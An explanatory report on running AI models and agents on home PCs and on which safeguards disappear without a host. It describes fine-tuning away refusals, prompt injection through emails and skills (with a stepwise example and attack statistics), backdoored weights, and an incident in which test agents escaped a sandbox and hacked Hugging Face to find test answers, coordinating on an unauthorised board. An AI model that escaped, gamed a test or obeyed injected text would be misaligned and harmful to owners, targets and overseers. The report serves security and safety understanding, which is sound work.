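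This would slow home agents down but wouldn't stop all of them. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per simulated attack. If only one token in a hundred is newly written, as on the two-card home server described earlier, an RTX 5090 could write the required one million tokens in about five hours. A datacenter can run many attempts at once and use a larger model for each. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, and that part of the progress will reach home PCs more slowly.

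Growth in graphics card memory is no longer helping home PCs catch up. The move from 24 to 32 GB raised Epoch AI's limit on model size by more than 40%, but the memory shortage has since made cards with more memory much more expensive. Until prices fall, most of the improvement has to come from better models.

Developers could also stop publishing weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that delays between a model's announcement and the release of its weights had grown, and that the reasons for them had shifted from safety reviews to business. Meta moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. In July 2026, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, which would affect most of the best open models.

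Small models have been less affected so far. Alibaba restricts commercial use of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model but published the 27B version under the permissive Apache licence, and Meta released the home-size Muse Glimmer after it had closed its main model. A company can keep its best model private, distil it and give away the small version to attract customers to its cloud service or, in NVIDIA's case, to sell chips. This could continue even if the best models were all closed, but developers without a strong model of their own to distil would fall behind if the companies hosting those models stopped others from training on their output. Nobody can withdraw weights people have already downloaded, so if companies stopped publishing new ones, home models would stay at their current level.

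### Could human-level AI run on one gaming card?

We can't use the lag to answer this question, because no hosted model is at human level. When Epoch AI tested six models on its own work in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard it expects of employees. The debate instead starts from the human brain, which shows that human intelligence is possible with a certain amount of computation.

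Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate that amount in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods multiplies three rough figures:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons.
- Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average.
- A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal.

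The product is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough with the right software. In the speed test described earlier, an RTX 5090 performed about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second while reading a prompt, which is a fifth of Carlsmith's figure but well within the range.

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that one gaming card would probably be enough to run AGI. He thinks human intelligence depends on a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. A computer could run the algorithm directly instead of imitating the neurons that carry it out, just as a PC can add two numbers without simulating a pocket calculator's circuits. His argument concerns a future kind of AI, so progress in shrinking language models is only weak evidence for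 it.

Ajeya Cotra made a less optimistic assumption in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Her central estimate was that a model that could transform the economy would need about 10¹⁶ operations per second, because human designs might be less efficient than evolved ones. That is about 50 times what the RTX 5090 achieved in the reading test.

Memory may be a more serious obstacle than speed. Storing just one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 12,500 GB, about 390 times the memory of an RTX 5090. But the brain may store far less than one bit per synapse. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime, or 125 MB. His estimate covers what people can recall or recognise, not skills such as seeing and walking, so a complete mind could need far more memory.

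The estimates make it plausible that one card could run a human-level AI, but they don't show whether or when anyone will develop the software. They also cover only running the AI, not training it. A card that learned at human speed might need decades to match an adult. A developer would more likely train the system in a datacenter, and home PCs would get it only if the weights were published or stolen.

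## Which safeguards disappear when no company hosts the model?

Every safeguard that depends on a host disappears when a model runs on a home PC. No company filters its requests, checks who is using it, watches for abuse or can switch it off. The developer's safety training remains because it is part of the weights, but other people can remove it cheaply. How much this matters depends on what a home-size model lets people do that they couldn't already do with web search and hosted models, and there is much less evidence on that.

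### What happens to each control

Two recent works compare the controls on hosted and open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) comes from a group at universities, safety institutes and companies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes from staff at Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. The table applies their comparisons to a home PC.

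| Control | With a hosted model | With a model on a home PC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The host decides whether customers can retrain the model | The refusals come with the weights, but anyone can remove them |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs block harmful requests and answers | The owner has to install them and can switch them off |
| Identity checks | The host can ask who a customer is and reserve risky abilities for approved users | Usually none, because anyone can download the weights |
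| Logs and abuse detection | The host can look for suspicious patterns across all its customers | Only the owner has logs, if the harness keeps any |
| Account bans | The host can cut off a customer | There is no account to close |
| Updates | A fix reaches every customer at once | A fix reaches only the owners who install it |
| Withdrawal | The host can stop offering a faulty model | Existing copies keep working |
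| Shutdown | The host can stop the model while an agent is using it | Only somebody with access to the PC can stop it |

The middle column also applies to an agent that runs its harness at home but uses a hosted model, because the host can stop the agent's loop by refusing the next model call.

A company that hosts a model can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

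Filters are still useful to an owner who wants them. Tse and colleagues recommend publishing filters alongside the weights to prevent accidental misuse and deter people with little technical skill. On a gaming PC, a filter that is itself a language model takes up graphics memory, so some owners will leave it out to make room for a longer context.

### How long trained refusals last

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. This training changes the weights, so a downloaded copy refuses as the original does. But someone who has the weights can train the model further to remove the refusals.

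Removing a model's refusals takes little money and reduces its ability only slightly. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have used a small amount of extra training to defeat even the methods designed to resist tampering. A stronger safeguard might still take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) brought the refusal rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b close to 0% without lowering its scores on general tests.

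Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to modify one themselves. Thousands of modified text models are already in circulation, and one skilled team can supply everyone else. Trained refusals therefore protect mainly against accidents and casual misuse.

Owners can also weaken refusals accidentally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data damaged a model's safety training. An owner who trains a model to use certain tools could do the same damage and never notice, because tests of tool use don't measure refusals. Quantisation can also impair safety training, according to Casper and colleagues, and nearly every home set-up with a 27B model relies on it.

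### OpenAI's worst-case test

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so testing the published version doesn't show how dangerous it could become. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They played the role of an attacker in biology and in hacking, with expert knowledge and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. They used gpt-oss-120b, which is too large for a gaming card, rather than the 20B version that fits on one.

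For biology, they removed the model's refusals, trained it to research questions with a web browser, and added specialist material. The modified model was roughly as capable as o3, a hosted OpenAI model from April 2025. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

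The hacking training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice challenges, and its score on harder, professional ones rose by less than the margin of error. They also tested it in five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to complete a chain of steps. Every model, including o3, scored 0% there without hints. gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so removing its refusals didn't help. It mostly failed for reasons that have little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early.

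OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model stayed below "High", the level at which it considers a model able to significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, a model at that level could give beginners meaningful help with creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also argues for the release on the grounds that another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests.

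The study is good evidence about gpt-oss but weak on the models that people run at home now. OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data or a better harness might have raised the scores. The comparison with o3 is also out of date, because home-size models had nearly caught up with o3 by February 2026 and have become considerably better at agent work since. If poor agent skills held gpt-oss back at hacking, a current home-size model could do better without special training.

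Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models could reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A more durable approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. All had the same design and were trained on 550 billion tokens of text, but for some models the researchers first removed documents related to biological threats.

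The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which made up about 8% of the main training text. The strictest version removed all of them. In the last phase of training, a milder version passed the flagged documents to a small language model, which decided whether each was really about the subject, so harmless biology was more likely to stay. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

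The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, and about as well on everything else the researchers tested. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing subject matter, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't weaken the effect of the filtering, but it quickly defeated a safeguard the researchers had added after training.

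This isn't a high barrier in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two datacenter GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to get good material, since the research dataset they used and its related tests cost over $200,000 to create. They haven't measured how much protection this gives.

Filtering is less useful against an agent that can search the web. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against retraining and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the text could read it without the model. That is true for single facts, but an agent might also explain the text and connect it with other sources. A model without background knowledge might search badly, as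 a non-expert does. Casper and colleagues found no test of this in large models.

The evidence is also limited because the models were deliberately modest and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. The original test questions were so easy to guess that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and the researchers had to remove many of them to get a meaningful result. Filtering also seems to work much better for precise scientific knowledge than for general behaviour such as abusive language. In hacking, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so it would be hard to remove what helps attackers without also removing what helps defenders.

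OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without these reductions. This may be because half of a large dataset is enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the subject. Filtering only works before training, so it can't make the models already on people's PCs safer.

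### Known cases of misuse

The best-known malware that uses a home-size language model is a demonstration. In August 2025, the security company ESET reported on PromptLock, a program that encrypts a victim's files and uses gpt-oss-20b to write some of its own code as it runs. News reports called it the first AI-powered ransomware. But ESET hadn't seen it used in an attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* says it came from an academic study.

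PromptLock still shows why a missing host matters. A host might notice malware sending it requests and close the account, but nobody can do that when the attacker runs the model. ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that the malware can contact a model on another machine, so the victim's PC doesn't need a powerful graphics card. A later laboratory study, *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), tested a small unmodified model inside malware and found that it often made practical errors, such as wrongly formed commands.

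The clearest real harm comes from open-weight image generators rather than language models. Modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. They also mention language models retrained specifically for malicious tasks. Their existence shows some demand for such models, but it doesn't show that the models have made any attack succeed.

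Criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools to assist cyberattacks, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Until 2025, the documented uses were mostly writing deceptive emails, speeding up malware development, researching targets and translating (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Home-size models can do much of this work.

The small number of known cases probably understates how often attackers misuse local models. Much of the evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from AI companies that found misuse of their own products. An attacker who uses a local model leaves no trace at those companies, and a victim who receives a well-written fraudulent email can't tell which model wrote it.

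### What a home-size model adds

Somebody who wants to cause harm can already use web search and hosted models. Web search finds information but doesn't adapt it to the person's situation. Hosted models are more capable than any model that runs on a gaming card, but they refuse some requests, and their hosts may keep logs. A modified home model adds the most for tasks that hosted models could help with if their safeguards didn't prevent it.

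Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. On general benchmarks, the best home-size models have since caught up with many hosted models from that year, so they may be able to give beginners some of the same help without the same safeguards.

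But general benchmarks are a poor guide to this risk. Home-size models often get facts wrong, and a beginner would have trouble spotting the errors, especially in laboratory work, where practical experience matters a great deal. The two biology studies described above don't settle the matter, because one used a model too large for a gaming card and the other used models weaker than their competitors of the same size.

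The evidence on hacking is somewhat better, and it suggests that smaller open models are useful assistants but can't yet run a difficult attack alone. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which one recent model could exploit familiar kinds of weakness but could not carry out a hard intrusion from start to finish. The report calls this ability "competent but clearly bounded" and rates it about equal to that of comparable open-weight models.

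Open models far too large for a gaming card can do more. After British and American government testers assessed one of them, Kimi K3, *Sovereign by necessity?* concluded that an open model could now, like closed ones, break into a weakly defended company network on its own. Home-size models trail the largest open ones by months rather than years on general tests, so they may soon catch up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that, for now, attacks by AI models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

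The risk of misuse depends on how many people can use a model as well as on how capable it is. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mostly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining such models takes expensive hardware. A model that fits on a home PC doesn't need that hardware, so many more attackers could use it, though it would help each of them less.

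Comparing a new model only with those already available can also hide a growing risk. Each developer can argue, as OpenAI did, that similar models exist and that one more changes little. Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level through small steps. Developers should therefore also ask what a model could do, regardless of what else is available.

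### When an agent causes harm that nobody intended

Company hosting didn't prevent the most serious known case of AI agents attacking an outside organisation on their own initiative. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models' hacking ability, with reduced safeguards and what was supposed to be no internet access. The models broke out and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. About 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

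Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they were trying to do well on their test by finding its answers in the site's data. A research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release was mainly responsible.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. The behaviour had first appeared more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found evidence that its own training may have reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

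Hosting was more useful after the attack. OpenAI could reconstruct events because it had records of what the agents had done and written. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But these investigators depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and the company still hadn't disclosed everything, according to the headline of Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

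An incident on a home PC would differ in several ways:

- **It would be much smaller.** AMD's 32 GB workstation card can run two agents with long contexts at once, so 700 would need about 350 such cards. The models would also be weaker.
- **Fewer people could notice the early signs.** A host can compare thousands of runs, but an owner sees only a few and may be asleep while the agent works.
- **The target could still defend itself.** Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials without OpenAI's help and published its own technical account of the attack. Another target could also block the home PC's internet address.
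- **The cause might remain unknown.** The agent's messages and reasoning would be on the owner's disk, if anywhere, and investigators would need access to them.
- **A fix would spread slowly.** If the fault came from the model's training, every copy would have it, and each owner would have to install a corrected version.

The July incident is a poor guide to how often a home agent would attack anyone, because the circumstances were unusual and most home agents don't run hacking tests. Smaller accidents, such as the deleted files that Thinking Machines warns about, are much more likely.

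Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Z.AI, which helped write the list, has a commercial interest in open models. We would also expect little evidence if nobody collects logs from home agents. In their favor, the largest incident so far happened inside a company with every control in the table.

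### The case for models without a host

Supporters of open weights argue that host-side safeguards require people to trust a few companies too much. The Hugging Face attack and the faulty GPT-4o update support this argument. A host's updates can reach all its customers at once, whether they fix a mistake or introduce one. An owner with a local copy can keep a version that works, even if a company changes the model, raises the price or closes the service.

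Privacy is a second argument for running the model at home. To detect abuse, a host has to process what its customers send, and an agent sends far more than a chatbot user does. Logs that could reveal a criminal also contain other people's emails, invoices and medical letters. Someone who runs the model at home doesn't have to trust a host's promises about how it will use or protect that data.

Hosting also gives a company the **power** to decide which requests are acceptable, which customers may use the strongest abilities and what everyone pays. If only a few companies in a few countries offer capable models, they make these decisions for everyone else. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights make it easier for new companies to compete and for people in poorer countries to adapt models to their own languages and needs. Developers of hosted models may see little profit in making these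 adaptations.

**Outside research** also depends on open weights. Some methods for studying how a model works need direct access to its weights, and a hosted service normally provides only the model's answers. With the weights, outsiders can check a developer's claims, repeat experiments and publish unwelcome results without permission. The release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models to enable such research. Security teams can also adapt an open model to find weaknesses in their own systems without sending the details to another company.

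These are strong arguments. According to Tse and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report accepts that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. But some of the benefits don't require publishing the weights. A developer can give researchers or security teams special access, although it then chooses who can examine its work. Published weights also don't guarantee openness about safety. Most developers of open models keep their training data private, and few report how their models behave after tampering.

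The main disagreement is about how capable a model must be before the risk outweighs these benefits. A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later, but it can't take the weights back once they are published. This is a good reason to delay the release of a model with dangerous new abilities, but a much weaker reason to hold back a home-size model when people can already download equally capable ones.

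## Is a local agent safer for its owner?

A local agent keeps its owner's data away from AI companies, but it doesn't protect the owner from people who try to trick the agent or from the agent's own mistakes. The models small enough for a home PC that researchers have tested are also easier to trick than the most resistant hosted models. Faults in the harness endanger the owner whether the model runs at home or on a company's servers.

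### What stays private

When the harness and the model both run at home, the owner's requests, the files the agent opens and the text it writes can stay on the PC. No AI company can read them, keep copies, hand them to a court or lose them in a data breach. Strangers can't read them either, unless the owner leaves the model server open to the internet. The agent can also sort documents or write code while the internet is down.

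This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a hosted agent sends personal content off the device throughout a task (*Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?*, 2026). In IT Brew's *The case for bringing AI compute in-house (and on a road trip)*, Parker Johnston of the technology company Insight gives the example of a bank that could process a loan application on its own machine and delete the files immediately, without wondering who else had access to them.

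A local agent still sends data out when it searches the web, uses connected accounts or runs a step on a hosted service. If it reads a medical letter and then looks up the drugs mentioned, the search engine receives the drug names.

A different division of work can limit the information a hosted model receives. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* examines a design in which the hosted model receives only the owner's request, not the contents of the owner's files, and writes a program to carry it out. The program runs at home. When it has to interpret an email or a document, it sends the text to a small local model with a single question about it.

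Keeping everything at home also makes the PC a more valuable target, because it now stores the agent's memory and logs, along with passwords and keys to online services. Neil Ward-Dutton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told IT Brew that companies using local AI still have to protect keys and credentials and monitor access to system resources. Few households can do this as well as a company's security team. Disk encryption protects the data if somebody steals the PC, but it doesn't stop malware from reading the data while the owner is logged in.

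### How an attacker can take over an agent

An agent is vulnerable when it combines private data, text from strangers and the power to act, whether its model runs in a datacenter or on a home PC. The model can't reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from the strangers' text in its prompt. An agent that reads only its owner's notes would rarely encounter an attacker's instructions, and one that can't send, change or buy anything could do little harm by following them.

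The risk also depends on how the owner sets up the agent. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists things that make an attack on OpenClaw more serious, including access for several users, third-party add-ons and connections to sensitive accounts.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a test case that shows how a prompt injection works:

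1. An attacker sends an email that looks like ordinary marketing but contains an instruction for the agent.
2. The owner asks the agent to check the inbox for urgent messages.
3. The harness fetches the messages and adds them to the prompt, including the attacker's.
4. The model obeys the hidden instruction. It marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.
5. The owner reads a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

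The owner could find the attack in the harness's record of tool calls, but these records are often too long for anyone to check. A local model offers a small advantage because its owner can read all of its written reasoning, which hosts usually hide. Alex Lisle, chief technology officer of the security company Reality Defender, told IT Brew that this was one reason he liked open-weight models. Dziemian and colleagues doubt that access to the reasoning helps much, because it is also long and complicated.

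Attackers may also try to steal data, and even an agent that can't send email may leak private text through its web search tool. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) reports that xAI's models were the most vulnerable, followed by those of Alibaba's Qwen team and Meta. Almost no attacks succeeded against models from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. This is a concern for home users because Qwen and Meta develop many of the models that fit on a gaming card.

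An injection can also outlast the task it arrived in. If the agent saves the attacker's instruction in its memory, the harness may add it to prompts weeks later. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested OpenClaw with two models in 205 attack cases. With both models, OpenClaw defended poorly when it took in outside content and when it updated its stored state.

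### Are home-size models easier to trick?

The most relevant comparison suggests that a current home-size model is much easier to trick than a good hosted one. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested attacks on Qwen3.6-35B, which fits on a 24 GB card at 4 bits, and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small hosted model. Both worked as agents in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks.

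Two other studies compare a wider range of models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports how five models responded to instructions hidden in documents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long terminal tasks, with attacks hidden in files, program output and other material the agent would come across. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, except in the second row, which shows the share of test cases in which at least one attempt worked.

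| Test | Open models of home size | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Damianakis and Psounis, one fixed attack | Qwen3.6-35B: 10.4% | Claude Haiku 5.5: 4.1% |
| Damianakis and Psounis, up to 601 attempts | Qwen3.6-35B: 68.2% | Claude Haiku 5.5: 6.2% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Mistral-7B: 83.8%<br>Llama 3.1 8B: 85.5%<br>Qwen2.5-7B: 89.7% | Claude Sonnet 5: 10.7%<br>GPT-4o: 55.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B: 10.4%<br>Gemma 3 27B: 13.8%<br>Qwen2.5-32B: 25.7%<br>Llama 3.2 3B: 29.9% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 8.4%<br>GPT-5.4: 12.6%<br>GPT-5: 26.3%<br>Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 41.9% |

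The fixed attack showed only a modest difference between Qwen3.6-35B and Haiku 5.5. The difference was much larger when the attacking program could rewrite its message after each failure. Another attacking program, trained in advance, succeeded against Qwen in 84.1% of cases with up to 41 attempts, but against Haiku in only 5.2% of cases, even with 100 attempts.

These tests gave the attacker a large advantage. The attacking program knew what the user had asked for and could see whether each attempt had worked, while a stranger sending an email usually knows neither. But the trained program broke Qwen on the first attempt in 42.6% of cases, so the model's weakness doesn't depend entirely on repeated attempts. Haiku's side of the comparison is less certain because Damianakis and Psounis tested it on 97 cases and Qwen on 949.

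INFUSE, by contrast, found similar average attack success rates for the seven open models (about 20%) and the twelve hosted ones (19%). Many of the hosted models were old or inexpensive, so their average is weak evidence about the best ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of resistance because a spending cap cut its runs short.

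### Size is a poor guide to resistance

A larger model isn't reliably harder to trick. In INFUSE, the larger Llama and Gemma models resisted attacks better than the smaller ones, but Qwen2.5-32B did worse than Qwen2.5-14B. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) also found that attack success rates didn't fall steadily as model size increased. In its tests, attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, 42.5% against a 4-bit Qwen2.5-14B and 27.1% against Llama 3.1 8B.

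A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to trick 13 large models. They found only a weak link between a model's science score and its resistance that could easily be due to chance, and concluded that the developer's training methods mattered more. Although GPT-5 is a capable model, in INFUSE it often treated a hidden instruction as a necessary part of the job, so it obeyed the attacker and still completed the user's task.

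A weak model can seem safe because it misses the attacker's instructions. In tests on legal and other professional tasks, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenClaw succeeded 65.0% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 12.5% with Claude Opus 4.6. With the open-weight OSS-120B, the rate was 30.9%, partly because its limited context made it miss the injected text. An agent on an 8 GB card might escape some attacks the same way, but it would also miss parts of the owner's documents.

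Publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself make the model easy to trick. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested attacks meant to make an agent do something close to its assigned task but incorrect. On the first attempt, the attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time against the open-weight Kimi K3, 13.7% against OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% against Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3 is far too large to run on a gaming card, but its result suggests that developers could also make smaller open models more resistant.

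Extra training may already help models resist injections. *Qwen3.6 27B SecOPD*, a model on Hugging Face, is Qwen3.6-27B retrained on 19,000 examples with simulated injections. Its makers report that the success rate of a strong automated attack fell from 97.9% to 9.0%. This result needs independent confirmation. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model with similar training, failed against 94.0% of the same attacks.

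Attackers can download the same open-weight model the owner uses and practise attacks on it without a host noticing. The harness limits this advantage somewhat. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks with the same models in two other harnesses, only 22% worked again.

No model is safe enough to trust with unlimited access. In the competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's own tests of agents using GPT-5.6 gave rates of 2.94% to 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

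1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 39% chance in 100. At 8.5% per attempt, the chance is 59% in 10 attempts.

### OpenClaw's security record

OpenClaw's developers published 602 security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. Zhang, Li and colleagues collected the advisories and studied 446 of them in detail in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). In the advisories they studied, 12 vulnerabilities are rated critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low.

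The most common fault, with 77 cases, was that OpenClaw allowed an action without properly checking that the person had permission. In 31 cases, a request could reach files outside its intended folder, and in 30, an attacker could run commands on the PC. These mistakes are familiar from ordinary software, but they are more dangerous in an agent because every part of the harness has the same access to files, passwords and commands as the agent.

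The developers fixed most of these faults. Zhang and colleagues found the code changes that fixed 472 of the 602. They couldn't identify a change for the other 130, though those may also have been fixed. The number of advisories is high partly because people were closely examining a popular new program. But the pace didn't slow during the period. Of the 446 advisories studied, 229 appeared in the first two months and 217 in the following six weeks. An owner who stopped updating OpenClaw in March would have missed many fixes.

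Later code still contained weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues scanned the June version with their own tools, checked 50 of the warnings by hand, and judged six to be genuine. Standard security scanners would probably have missed most such faults, since two widely used ones together detected 31% of the vulnerabilities in a test set of past advisories.

### Faults of the harness and faults of the model

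A better model can't fix a faulty harness. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model refuses a dangerous request, but the harness loses the refusal when it processes the reply. The harness might also run an add-on's setup program before checking whether the add-on has permission to run.

Comparing several models in one harness can help locate a fault. *LivePI* (2026) found that instructions hidden in group chats succeeded against every model it tested, which suggests that the fault lay at least partly in how the agent handled chat messages. Instructions hidden in emails succeeded between 2.0% and 20.0% of the time depending on the model, so the choice of model mattered for those attacks.

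Some harnesses depend less than others on the model for security. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes attacks on OpenClaw and a rival harness, IronClaw, with several models. IronClaw's results were the same with every model in all but one test. OpenClaw's results varied more, and some attacks succeeded even with the most capable model. Someone who runs a small model therefore has a particularly good reason to choose a harness that enforces its own limits.

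### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, have been a separate problem. A skill combines a tool with instructions for using it, so a malicious one can run harmful code or give the model harmful instructions. Anyone can upload a skill to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry (*VeriGrey*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have found over 300 malicious skills on ClawHub and similar sites.

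Security companies began documenting these attacks within months of OpenClaw's release. Koi Security described a campaign called ClawHavoc, according to *ASTELD* (2026). Trend Micro reported skills that installed Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords from Macs, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). That program wouldn't run on a Windows gaming PC, but an attacker could package Windows malware in the same way.

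Badly written skills can also expose private data. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that the security company Snyk found more than 280 skills that leaked keys or personal information. Some skills put passwords or keys into the model's prompt, which sends them to the host if the model is hosted. If the model runs locally, they stay on the PC at first, but an attacker could still steal them later through prompt injection.

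Automatic scanners can now check individual skills for malicious content, but they don't show what an agent will do with a skill after installing it. In early 2026, the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub let agents find and install other skills by themselves, so owners may never see what their agents install.

### Ordinary accidents

An agent can also do serious damage without an attacker. In February 2026, Meta's director of AI alignment said publicly that OpenClaw had deleted her emails and that she "had to run to my Mac mini", Business Insider reported. Her job is to make AI systems behave as intended, so expertise evidently doesn't prevent such accidents. An owner can switch off a PC at home, but only if somebody notices the problem and is close enough to reach the machine.

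These accidents are probably more common with weaker models, which make more mistakes when they use tools. If a shop's confirmation page fails to load and the agent repeats its order, the owner may pay twice. An agent can also misread a quantity and order 12 boxes instead of 12 bottles, and no security software would treat that as an attack.

### Tampered model downloads

A model file can be dangerous even if the harness is sound. Files in some older formats can run code when a program loads them. The formats now common for home models, GGUF and safetensors, store mainly numbers and settings, which greatly reduces this risk.

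The weights themselves can contain a **backdoor**, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular word or situation triggers it. Someone can create one by training the model on examples of that behaviour. *Qwen3.6 27B SecOPD* is a model made more resistant through extra training, with the changes merged into its weights. The same procedure could make a model less resistant, and the owner couldn't see the difference by opening the file. Ordinary benchmarks probably wouldn't reveal it either.

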